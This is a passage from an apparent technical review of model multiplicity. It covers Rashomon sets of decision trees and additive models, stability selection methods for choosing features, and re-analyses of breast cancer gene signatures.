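ε ≥ 2 × (share of cases removed) / (best objective)

If the best objective is 0.30, a list needs a tolerance of 6.7% to contain every tree that could become the best after any 1% of the cases are removed. For 3%, the tolerance must be 20%. In experiments on restaurant coupons, most good trees remained good after a particular 1% of the respondents were removed, but the best tree could change.

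### Listing the best trees first

The analyst has to set TreeFARMS's tolerance in advance. If it is too high, the program may try to build billions of trees, and stopping it early doesn't guarantee that it has found the best ones. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* with SORTD, which produces the trees in order of their objective, best first. The analyst can therefore stop after any number of trees without missing a better one.

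SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each branch and combines them only when needed. Suppose the best subtrees on the left and right both have an objective of 0.10, and the second-best have 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right. The best tree combines the two best subtrees, for a total of 0.20. The next-best tree must replace one of them with the second-best subtree on the same side, for a total of 0.50 or 0.42. SORTD returns the tree at 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. It also handles the bottom two levels of each tree by counting how often pairs of features occur together, which avoids splitting the data repeatedly. SORTD runs up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS.

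Arslan and colleagues used SORTD to test whether a researcher needs a large set of trees. They measured a feature's importance by leaving it out, listing the best trees again and recording how much the trees' objectives rose. They compared the importance values from the single best tree with those from the best 10,000 on 29 data sets, each redrawn 20 times.

| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
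|---|---|---|
| Same top five features (overlap of at least 0.8) | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
| Similar full ranking (Kendall's τ of at least 0.7) | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share four features score only 0.67, so 0.8 is a strict standard. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of features, and 0.7 means that about 85% of pairs are in the same order. So the best tree alone usually identified the leading features but rarely got the rest of the ranking right. A scientist would need more than one tree to say that one gene matters more than another further down the list.

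This test can show agreement even when the 10,000 trees use different features. If two features are near-copies, leaving out either one barely reduces performance, so both rank low with one tree or with 10,000, even if half of the trees use the first and half use the second.

### Faster lists that may miss some trees

PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile and colleagues, speeds up the search by accepting a small risk of missing good trees. TreeFARMS discards a partial tree only if even a perfect completion would miss the threshold. PRAXIS completes the partial tree with a fast, nearly greedy method and discards it if the result misses the threshold. A better completion might have met the threshold, so PRAXIS can lose good trees, but every tree it returns belongs in the set.

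On 22 data sets for which the exact set of near-optimal trees is known, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. With a tolerance of 3% and trees of depth five, it took 0.09 seconds on the COMPAS data set, compared with 7 seconds for SORTD and 65 for TreeFARMS. It also finished in 40 minutes on a physics data set with 11 million cases, where none of the other methods finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. On two of the largest problems, RESPLIT, an earlier approximation from 2025, found no trees in the near-optimal set, while PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

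Heile and colleagues conclude that missing so few trees is unlikely to change later analyses. This is probably true of averages over the set, but each end of an importance range depends on a single tree, which could be among the missing 2%. Xin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they estimated the ranges from random samples of the exact set. They usually needed about a quarter of the trees to match the true range.

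### Additive models form an ellipsoid

A generalised additive model adds up one curve for each feature. Each curve is often a step function, with one coefficient for each interval of the feature's values. Because the coefficients can take any value, there are infinitely many good models and nobody can list them all, but the full set can have a simple shape.

With squared error, this shape is exactly an ellipsoid. Write w for a model's coefficients, w* for the best ones and A for the matrix of average products of the features. Then:

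L(w) = L* + (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*)

There is no linear term because the loss is flat at its minimum. The Rashomon set consists of all coefficients for which the last term is at most ε. These coefficients form an ellipsoid centred on w*, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.99, the best model has coefficients (1, 0). With a tolerance of 0.02, the set of near-optimal models is an ellipse about 14 times as long as it is wide, with the models x2 and 2·x1 − x2 at its two ends. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients quite precisely but barely constrain how it is divided between them.

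Logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, is only approximately quadratic, and only near its minimum. There, half the matrix of second derivatives takes the place of A. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, start from this approximation, then adjust the ellipsoid's centre and shape to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all the models sampled from it within the tolerance. This took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three of their data sets.

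The ellipsoid covers one fixed set of intervals. Merging two intervals forces their coefficients to be equal, which cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. The cross-section is also an ellipsoid and takes less than a millisecond to calculate, so Zhong and colleagues can cover many simpler models after doing the slow calculation only once.

A feature's importance here is the average distance of its curve from zero, with more weight given to intervals that contain more cases. Finding the lowest importance within the ellipsoid is a convex problem, so a standard solver does it reliably. To find the highest, the solver has to try the possible combinations of positive and negative coefficients. Among models within 1% of the best loss on a diabetes data set, blood glucose had both the highest minimum importance and the highest maximum importance of any feature. Body mass index and age also had relatively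 high minimums, so good models depend on them too.

This measure doesn't scramble feature values, so it avoids the unrealistic cases that Hooker and Mentch warned about. But it can still give high values to features that cancel each other out. In the two-feature example, the size of x1's coefficient ranges from 0 to about 2 within the ellipse.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the shapes of individual curves, which researchers sometimes interpret as discoveries about a disease. In data from intensive care patients, the curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, had a sudden deep dip at about 330. A doctor might take this for a real threshold. The group drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid and found a downward jump at that point in 7,012 of them and an upward jump in some of the others. Only about 12 in every 100,000 patients fell in the interval, so the curve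 could take almost any value there without affecting the loss. The 70% figure depends on the tolerance and on treating every point in the ellipsoid as equally likely, so it isn't the probability that the dip is real. The upward jumps are more informative because they show that the data don't determine even the direction of the effect.

### Sparse linear models and near-copies

The ellipsoid shows how coefficients can vary when the features stay the same, but scientists often also have to choose which features to include. For generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) lists the sets of at most k features that can produce a good model. Each set counts once, with its best coefficients, so the list is finite.

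The search branches on whether to include each feature, one feature at a time. At each step it calculates a lower bound on the loss and abandons the branch if the bound exceeds the threshold, much as TreeFARMS does. A graphics processor handles thousands of branches at once. If the list would be too long, the program keeps only the best models, and its guarantee then covers those models rather than the full Rashomon set.

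The 1,000 logistic regressions described earlier came from this program. In the synthetic data used to fit them, ten features affected the outcome, at positions 100, 200 and so on. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The features that appeared most often in the good models were mostly these ten, but feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that either could replace the other.

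A researcher who fitted only the best model would have no reason to doubt feature 599. The list shows that feature 600 does about as well, but not which of the two affects the outcome. This is a single synthetic example with strongly correlated features, but real measurements of neighbouring genes or brain regions can be at least as strongly correlated.

### The Rashomon ratio and noisy outcomes

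The size of a Rashomon set is hard to interpret without the size of the model class. The Rashomon ratio divides one by the other:

Rashomon ratio = number of models in R(ε) / number of models in F

For models with continuous coefficients, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. It is the probability that a model picked at random from the class is good, and it can be tiny even when the set is huge. Heile and colleagues cite a calculation by Lesia Semenova and colleagues in which large Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points, made up about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent of the class. Discarding partial trees saves so much work because good models are such a small share of the class.

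Semenova and colleagues have also argued that noisy outcomes lead to larger Rashomon ratios. Part of the reason is simple algebra. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability q, regardless of the features. A model that was right is now wrong with probability q, and a model that was wrong is now wrong with probability 1 − q. Its expected error becomes:

L_q(f) = q + (1 − 2q) · L(f)

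The differences between models therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 2q. Suppose two models have errors of 10% and 13%. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, their errors become 26% and 27.8%. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.8, so a tolerance of two points now includes both. The second model's error was 30% higher than the first's and is now only 7% higher. No model leaves the set, because the order of the models stays the same and all the gaps shrink.

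This holds when the objective is the error alone. If the objective includes a penalty per leaf, noise also makes large trees less attractive. For example, a split that corrects 1.5% of the cases without noise corrects only 0.9% with noise, which is less than a 1% penalty for the extra leaf. As described earlier, noise leads analysts to choose a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models is good.

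A larger fraction of good models doesn't necessarily mean more good models. If one in a million of 10¹⁸ complex trees is good, there are 10¹² good trees. If one in ten of 10⁹ simple trees is good, the fraction is 100,000 times larger, but there are only 10⁸ good trees. The fraction may be more useful than the count to someone who wants an accurate, readable model, but it can mislead a scientist who wants to know how many explanations the data allow.

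Noise isn't the only cause of a large set, as the MNIST digits show. The algebra also assumes that errors in the outcome are equally likely in every case. If doctors misdiagnose one group of patients more often than another, the noise can change how the models rank and favour those that reproduce the doctors' mistakes.

### What a complete list leaves out

Finding even one best tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for all large problems. Exact lists are therefore practical only for shallow trees and moderate numbers of features. SORTD handled most of its test problems within seconds at a depth of five, but it took nearly 35 hours on a data set with 472 yes-or-no features. Gene expression studies often have thousands of features with continuous values.

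TreeFARMS, SORTD and PRAXIS all require yes-or-no features, so the analyst has to turn a feature like age into questions such as "under 25?" before the search begins. The list is complete only for the questions the analyst chose. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an algorithm that lists trees over continuous features exactly. Its experiments show that coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees and important features. Some earlier ranges of importance may therefore be too narrow, or may omit a feature because the analyst didn't include a useful cut-off for it.

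A list also covers only one class of models and only the features that were measured. Even if every good tree of depth four depends on prior convictions, a neural network or an additive model might predict as well without them.

Finally, these algorithms calculate the objective on the data used for fitting, so the list is exact only for that sample. On new cases, some trees on the list will predict worse than some that fell just outside the threshold. The list can also change with the sample, so a complete list of 10¹² trees for one group of defendants can differ from the list for another. Because this can change importance values based on the Rashomon set, Arslan and colleagues redrew each data set 20 times.

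## Redrawing the data to see which features are selected again

Listing every good tree is impractical for studies with thousands of features, but a test that takes less computation works with almost any method that selects features. The researcher draws many new samples from the existing data, runs the same selection on each one and compares the resulting lists. Diaconis and Efron did this with the hepatitis records. Selection stability is the extent to which a method picks the same features each time.

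### Lists that overlap by chance

The obvious measure of stability, the share of features that two lists have in common, tends to rise with the length of the lists even when the features are chosen at random. With ten features to choose from, two lists of eight must share at least six, while two random lists of two usually share none. A method can therefore appear more stable merely because it selects more features.

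Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures. They argued that a measure should work for lists of different lengths, fall as the selection of each feature becomes more variable, and stay within fixed limits. It should also reach its maximum when all the lists are identical and at no other time, and its expected value for random lists should not depend on their length. None of the 15 met all five requirements, so they proposed a new one:

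Φ = 1 − (average of s² over all features) / ( (k/p) · (1 − k/p) )

Here p is the number of features and k is the average number selected. For a feature that appears in a fraction h of the M lists, s² = M/(M − 1) · h(1 − h). s² is zero if the feature appears in every list or in none, and highest if it appears in half of them. The denominator is the average s² expected for random lists of the same lengths. Φ is therefore 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones.

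Suppose a method selects three of six features in each of four redraws:

| Feature | Redraw 1 | Redraw 2 | Redraw 3 | Redraw 4 | Share h | s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | no | yes | no | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | no | no | yes | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F | no | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0 |

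The average s² is 0.167 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Φ is 0.33. On average, a pair of these lists shares two of its three features, while random lists would share 1.5. If the same four lists came from a set of 100 features, random lists would share only 0.09 features and Φ would be 0.66.

With two categories, selected and not selected, Φ is identical to Fleiss's kappa, a measure of how far several doctors agree when they sort the same patients. Nogueira and colleagues therefore borrow kappa's confidence intervals and its scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. More redraws make the interval narrower, but they don't add new patients to the data.

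### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used redraws to choose the features, where earlier work had mostly used them to check a finished list. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on this half. With the lasso, do this for a range of penalties.
3. Repeat about 100 times and record, for each penalty, the share of subsamples in which the method selects each feature.
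4. Keep every feature whose share reaches a threshold π at one or more of the penalties. The usual thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

The selection method doesn't have to be the lasso. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), for example, combines the procedure with boosting.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, using measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of riboflavin (vitamin B2) production. To know the right answer in advance, they picked six genes from the 200 most strongly associated with riboflavin and shuffled the values of all the others across the samples. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six. The test was easier than a real study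 because the shuffling also broke the correlations between the six genes and the rest.

### The bound on false selections

The procedure comes with a limit on the expected number of irrelevant features it keeps, E(V):

E(V) ≤ q² / ( (2π − 1) · p )

Here q is the average number of features that one subsample selects, counted over all the penalties. With 1,000 features, 20 selected per subsample and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the limit to 2.

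The formula comes from pairing halves of the data that have no cases in common. If a run selects 20 of 1,000 features and is no worse than random guessing, it selects any given irrelevant feature with a probability of at most 2%. The two halves of a pair give independent results, so the probability that both select the feature is at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A feature selected in 90% of all halves is missing from only 10% of them, so it must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. For an irrelevant feature, the expected share of such pairs is at most 0.0004, so the probability that the share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0004 / 0.8 = 0.0005. Over 1,000 features, this adds up to at most 0.5 false selections on average.

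The figure of 2% depends on two assumptions. One is that the method selects relevant features at least as readily as irrelevant ones, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann call harmless. The other, which is much stronger, is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change their chances of selection. This is true if they are all independent, but usually not if one of them is correlated with a real cause and the others aren't. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that they can't guarantee exchangeability for real data, although the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

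Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by drawing the subsamples in complementary pairs, two halves with no case in common. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original theorem applies to the average over every possible half-size subsample. But their bound is on a different quantity, the number of selected features that a single run on half the data would rarely select, whether or not they are relevant. In the example, "rarely" means in at most 2% of runs. The procedure then keeps at most 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5% as many of these features as a single run does, again at most 0.5. If, for each feature, the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution, a sharper version of the theorem lowers the limit to 0.17 for 50 pairs.

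### An irrelevant feature in every list

Shah and Samworth's limit doesn't cover irrelevant features that the method selects in nearly every run. For example, suppose two independent features a and b produce the outcome, y = a + b + noise, and an irrelevant feature c has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three have variance 1. The covariance of c with the outcome is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while that of a or b is only 1, so the lasso selects c first. It also keeps c at every smaller penalty, although an ordinary regression on all three features would give c a coefficient close to zero. In a large data set, the lasso will therefore select c in practically every subsample, and collecting more data makes this error more consistent.

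Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated a case of this kind and proposed the randomised lasso, which raises the penalties of randomly chosen features in each run. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to double each feature's penalty in the example. With enough data and a small penalty, c's share falls from 100% to 62.5%, while a and b stay at 100%. A threshold of 90% now excludes c, but one of 60% does not. In the riboflavin test, the randomised lasso picked out all six genes before any shuffled one.

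*2D Stability Selection* (2026) targets the same kind of feature by adding several levels of random noise to the features and averaging the selection shares across those levels. Its error bound extends Shah and Samworth's. If the analyst tunes the penalty on the data, the bound requires tuning it separately within each half, because tuning it once on the full data would make the two halves dependent.

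### Near-copies split the selections

The main weakness of stability selection is that it can miss the most informative features when they are near-copies of each other. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. The outcome depends on a quantity Z and, slightly less, on a measured feature. The researcher can't measure Z but has two proxies for it, each equal to Z plus a little noise. Once the lasso has selected one proxy, the other adds almost nothing, so the lasso selects the weaker feature next. Which proxy it selects first depends on the subsample. As the full sample grows and the proxies become more accurate, the share of subsamples in which each proxy is selected approaches 1/2, while the weaker feature's share approaches 1. At any threshold clearly above 0.5, stability selection therefore drops both proxies and keeps the weaker feature,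 although either proxy alone would predict better.

Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 cases with ten proxies for Z, ten weaker features that affected the outcome directly and 80 irrelevant features. Because selections were split among the ten proxies, stability selection tended to fill its list with the weaker features, and for most list lengths it predicted worse than the plain lasso. Yet over 1,000 simulated data sets it had the highest stability (measured by Φ) at most list lengths, because it left out the proxies and selected the weaker features in order of their strength. A researcher who compared the methods by stability alone would have preferred stability selection, even though it left out the proxies for Z, the strongest influence on the outcome.

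One possible remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned, is to count how often a run selects at least one feature from a related set. Faletto and Bien developed this into cluster stability selection. If one proxy appears in 49% of the subsamples and the other in a different 49%, at least one of them appears in 98%, so their cluster easily passes the threshold. Shah and Samworth's bounds still hold, with clusters in place of features. The analyst then averages the members of each selected cluster into a single feature, which cancels some of their noise. Keeping only each cluster's most frequently selected member gives a shorter list, but in the simulations this predicted less well and was less stable.

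They tried the method on 1,058 lines of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, using 1,000 genetic variants to predict flowering time. Plants tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants are near-copies of each other. The researchers grouped correlated variants and repeated the analysis on 100 random divisions of the data. The version that weighted each variant by how often the lasso selected it gave the best predictions. At most list lengths, the versions that averaged variants were also the most stable.

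The clusters depend on the analyst, who has to know them already or choose a correlation cut-off. A stable cluster shows only that some signal shared by its members helps to predict flowering time. A geneticist who wants to know which variant matters still has to separate the variants by experiment or find plants in which they don't occur together.

Another approach is to withhold some features in each run. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, draw random subsets of both features and cases. If each run independently offers each of two near-copies with probability 1/2, and the selection method picks one at random when it has both, it selects each near-copy in 75% of the runs that offer it, compared with 50% when every run offers both. According to Faletto and Bien, Beinrucker and colleagues found in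 simulations that this approach helps when features are highly correlated.

### Longer lists and thresholds set by the data

Stability selection often returns very few features, even when they are uncorrelated. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) attribute this to the method's upper bound on false selections, which is far higher than the actual number. To keep the bound within the target, the analyst has to restrict the lasso to strong penalties, at which many relevant features don't stand out from the noise. In their simulations, with 200 cases and 20 relevant features among 1,000, the lasso with a cross-validated penalty found about 14 relevant features but also more than 50 irrelevant ones. Stability selection usually selected no irrelevant features, but it found far fewer relevant ones than the lasso did.

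Their alternative uses a feature's share over the whole range of penalties, not just its highest point. One version turns a share h above one half into (2h − 1)³, counts lower shares as zero and averages the result over the penalties. A share of 90% then counts 64 times as much as a share of 60%. This allows a much tighter bound on false selections. In one simulated data set with 15 relevant features and a target of one false selection, three older versions of stability selection selected two or three of the relevant features. The new method selected six or eight, depending on the version, and the version that selected eight also made one false selection.

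Melikechi and Miller used independent features in these examples, so the results don't show how well the method handles near-copies. The formula suggests that it could do badly, because two near-copies that each have a share of 50% would both count as zero.

The threshold is also hard to choose. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that varying it between 60% and 90% made little difference, but Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, found large effects over a wider range. In their synthetic data, a threshold of 30% worked best with fewer than 75 cases, and 80% worked best with more than 500. They also predicted the severity of COVID-19 from 1,463 blood proteins. With a threshold of 30%, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.85. With 50%, the method selected no proteins and the area fell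 to 0.49.

Their own method, Stabl, sets the threshold from the data. It adds artificial features that have no relation to the outcome and runs the subsampling on real and artificial features together. Stabl uses the number of artificial features above a threshold to estimate how many of the real ones above it are false selections, then picks the threshold with the lowest estimated proportion of false selections. On a dataset of 37,184 features from pregnant women, Stabl with the lasso selected less than one twentieth as many features as the lasso alone and predicted pre-eclampsia about as well. Its lists were also more accurate than the lasso's on synthetic data, but Hédou and colleagues couldn't check this on the clinical data because nobody knows which of those features are relevant.

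Stabl relies on its artificial features behaving like the irrelevant real ones, which is again a form of exchangeability. If the analyst makes them by shuffling real values, they are uncorrelated with the real causes, so they don't help detect a feature like c, which the lasso selects because it is correlated with a and b.

### What stays the same in every redraw

Selection shares from half-size subsamples show how the method behaves with half the data, so a weak but real effect may look unstable even if the method would detect it reliably in the full sample. Comparing whole lists of selected features can instead overstate stability. Two half-size subsamples drawn separately share half of their cases on average, so their lists will tend to be more alike than lists from two independent studies. Splitting the data into complementary halves avoids this overlap.

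Redrawing the data can also hide multiplicity completely. Suppose a data set contains two exact copies of a feature, and the program always selects the one in the earlier column. The first copy can then appear in every list and the second in none. Φ may be 1, even though replacing the first copy with the second in any model would leave its loss unchanged.

In Parikh's terms, subsampling mainly reveals statistical multiplicity, which comes from finite and noisy data. This is a large part of the problem in practice. Parikh cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which the way the data were split often caused more variation in results than the random seed or the method's settings did. Subsampling reveals structural and procedural multiplicity only if a change of sample happens to move the method from one solution to another. To see the rest, an analyst has to change the model too, and some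 later methods vary the sample and the model together.

All the subsamples also come from the same study. If a hospital measured a protein badly or recruited unusual patients, every subsample has the same fault, and a feature that reflects it may be selected every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann cite earlier reports that lists of selected genes were unstable. For cancer prognosis, researchers could also compare gene lists from separate groups of patients.

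## Re-analyses of gene signatures for cancer prognosis

A gene signature is a list of genes with a rule that combines their measured activity into a score, which predicts a patient's outcome. Several research groups have published signatures for breast cancer prognosis, each from a separate group of patients, and two became commercial tests. The signatures list different genes, and other researchers have re-analysed the data to find out why. Breast cancer prognosis is therefore a well-documented case of model multiplicity in published science.

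### Two signatures with three genes in common

After surgery for early breast cancer, many patients would stay well without chemotherapy, but the usual clinical criteria identify them poorly. Gene signatures are meant to identify them better. To build one, researchers take stored tumour samples from patients whose later history they know and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tumour with a microarray, a chip that carries a probe for each gene. They discard genes whose activity hardly varies between tumours, rank the rest by how closely their activity is related to the outcome, and keep the top few dozen. Finally, they fit a prediction rule to these genes and test it on other patients.

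Laura van 't Veer and colleagues in Amsterdam published a 70-gene signature in 2002, and a group in Rotterdam published one with 76 genes in 2005.

| | Amsterdam, 70 genes | Rotterdam, 76 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used to choose the genes | 78 | 115 |
| Probes left after filtering | about 5,000 | about 17,800 |
| Ranking of genes | correlation with metastasis within five years | relation to time until metastasis, separately for tumours with and without oestrogen receptors |
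| Patients in the first test | 19 | 171 |

Both signatures predicted metastasis in patients whose data had not been used to choose the genes. The Rotterdam signature classified as high-risk 52 of the 56 test patients who developed metastases within five years, and 60 of the 115 who did not. Yet the two signatures share only three genes. This is partly because the groups used different chips, and only 38 of the 76 Rotterdam genes were on the Amsterdam chip, but three out of a possible 38 is still few. The Rotterdam group had also ranked its genes over 400 redrawn samples of its training patients, which reduced the influence of any single patient on the list but added no new patients.

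### The same data and method, with different patients

Different chips, patients and statistical methods could all explain the disagreement. To rule out most of these explanations, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, applied the Amsterdam method to the Amsterdam data alone, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They repeatedly drew 77 of the patients and listed the 70 genes most correlated with outcome. Any two groups shared at least 58 patients, but their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers drew the 77 with replacement, so that one patient could appear several times, the average fell to 12.2.

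Two random lists of 70 genes would share less than one gene on average, so the lists reflect a real signal. An overlap of 12.2 genes scores about 0.16 on the stability measure of Nogueira and colleagues, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lists from separate studies would probably overlap less, because two draws with replacement still have about 30 patients in common. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* (Drier and Domany, 2011) estimates a typical overlap of 2–3% when each study picks about 100 genes out of 10,000 using about 100 patients of its own.

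Unstable gene lists are a case of multiplicity only if the different lists predict about equally well. Ein-Dor and colleagues tested this by keeping the training patients fixed and dividing the ranked genes into consecutive blocks of 70. Seven other blocks predicted as well as the top 70, and the lowest of them held the genes ranked 701 to 770. They then repeated the analysis for 1,000 random divisions of the patients into training and test groups. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower block made no more errors than the top block in either group. With only 19 test patients, each error changes the error rate by about five percentage points, so some blocks probably matched the top one by luck. But averaged over all 1,000 divisions, low-ranked blocks still predicted about as well as high-ranked ones.

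The data explain both results. About 1,234 genes were correlated with outcome, though the researchers expected about a tenth of these correlations to be false. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients, chance moved a gene's correlation by about 0.1. A gene with a true correlation of 0.35 could therefore have a measured correlation of 0.45 in one group of patients and 0.25 in the next, enough to move it hundreds of places down the list.

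Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked outside the top 70, such as NRAS at 260 and IL-6 at 502. A laboratory that looked for drug targets only in the published signature would have missed them.

### How many patients a stable list needs

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated how many patients a study needs to produce a reproducible list. In their model, every gene has a true correlation with the outcome, and a study with n patients measures it with a random error. After a standard transformation of the correlations, the error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.12 for 77 patients. In one of their breast cancer data sets, the true correlations had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so chance affected the ranking of genes more than the true correlations did. Reducing the error to 0.02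 takes about 2,500 patients. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that two breast cancer lists would typically share half of their genes only if each came from several thousand patients.

The model treats the genes as independent, which they aren't. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List for Prediction*, proved that the model's assumptions conflict with others that analysts commonly make. If two genes are uncorrelated with each other, they can't both have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1. The model draws each gene's correlation separately, so it sometimes produces this impossible pair. Jacobovic also simulated data that severely violated the assumptions. The check that Ein-Dor and colleagues had used missed the violation, and the estimated number of patients came out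 too high. This casts doubt on the exact figure, but a simulation of one set-up doesn't show how many patients real studies need.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy of a prognostic gene signature*, tested the effect of sample size more directly. The study pooled 1,372 tumours from eight breast cancer data sets that used the same type of chip, and built signatures from groups of different sizes. The overlap between independently developed signatures grew roughly linearly with group size and averaged 16.56% with 600 patients. If it continued to grow at that rate, it would reach 50% at about 1,800 patients. That is fewer than Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated, but far more than the 78 or 115 behind the published lists.

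Predictions became stable with far fewer patients than the gene lists did. With 300 patients, different signatures agreed on up to 94.61% of predicted outcomes, although most of their genes still differed.

A larger study would give a more repeatable list, but not necessarily one that explains the disease. In 2005, Ein-Dor and colleagues suggested that breast cancer may consist of subgroups in which different "master genes" control metastasis. Such a gene could correlate strongly with outcome in its own subgroup but weakly in the others, so it might never reach the top of the ranking in a mixed group of patients, even a very large one. Kim's results give this idea some indirect support, since predictions were more accurate when the analysis included only patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors.

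### Signatures that did not predict

For many cancer signatures, unreliable prediction was a more basic problem than unstable genes. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) re-analysed seven published studies. It divided the patients at random into training and test groups many times, rather than just once, and chose the genes afresh each time. *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (Bischoff, 2005) reports that the error rate was so high that classification was very unreliable in five of the seven studies. Michiels and colleagues concluded that all seven had published overoptimistic results because their validation was inadequate. They also found that only a few genes were chosen consistently within any one data set.

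A single split of patients into training and test sets can mislead, because a researcher can divide the same patients in very many ways and may report a lucky split. Drier and Domany describe another common error, in which information about the test patients leaks into the training. This happens, for example, when someone chooses the genes using all the patients and only then sets some aside for testing.

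These failures need a different explanation from the one for the Amsterdam data. If no list predicts better than chance, the lists differ because the data contain little signal, and there are no good models to choose between. Researchers can tell the two situations apart by repeatedly splitting the data, as long as they compare the prediction errors as well as the selected genes.

### Why different genes give similar predictions

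Two signatures with similar error rates might fail on different patients, as the COMPAS models failed on different defendants. Fan, Oh and colleagues tested this in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (2006) by applying five predictors to the same 295 tumours. Four of the five agreed significantly on individual patients. The 70-gene signature and the Recurrence Score, a 21-gene test sold as Oncotype DX, agreed on 77–81% of patients. Two unrelated tests that each put half of the patients at high risk would agree on 50%. The overlap is substantial, but the two tests still disagreed on about one patient in five. Fan and colleagues concluded that the four predictors probably track a common set of biological characteristics.

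The main candidate is proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Fast-dividing tumours tend to have worse outcomes, and cell division changes the activity of many genes. Suppose a large number of genes each have a correlation of 0.4 with the rate of cell division and are otherwise independent. Any one of them predicts the rate poorly, but the average of 70 has a correlation of 0.96 with it, because the variation specific to each gene largely cancels out. A score from 70 completely different genes would also reach 0.96, and the two scores would have a correlation of 0.93 with each other. Since all the genes are equally informative, chance alone determines which ones rank highest in a given group of patients.

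Real genes are not equally informative or otherwise independent, so real signatures agree less well than in this calculation. The calculation still shows that the number of patients and the number of genes have separate effects. The ranking of genes is unstable when there are few patients, but this does not harm prediction when many genes carry the same signal.

### Random lists of genes

If this explanation is right, even genes picked without any regard to cancer should predict the outcome. Venet and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with survival. But 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 did better than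 95% of the random sets.

As a group, the published signatures were still better than chance selection, which would have put only two or three of the 47 above the 95% line. The result does more to weaken a common argument, used in many of the studies, that a significant association with survival is evidence that the genes, or the process they represent, matter in breast cancer. The association is weak evidence if most random lists of genes also have it. Signatures from work unrelated to cancer were also significantly associated with survival, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and one for social defeat in mice.

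Venet and colleagues traced the effect to cell division. They identified the genes whose activity in normal tissue is most closely correlated with that of PCNA, a standard marker of cell division, and adjusted the tumour data for them. The association with survival then almost disappeared for published and random signatures alike. This is plausible given the Amsterdam data, in which about a fifth of the 5,852 genes were correlated with outcome. A random list of 70 would contain about 15 such genes. If those 15 tracked cell division as in the calculation above and the other 55 were unrelated to it, the average of all 70 would still have a correlation of 0.59 with the rate of cell division.

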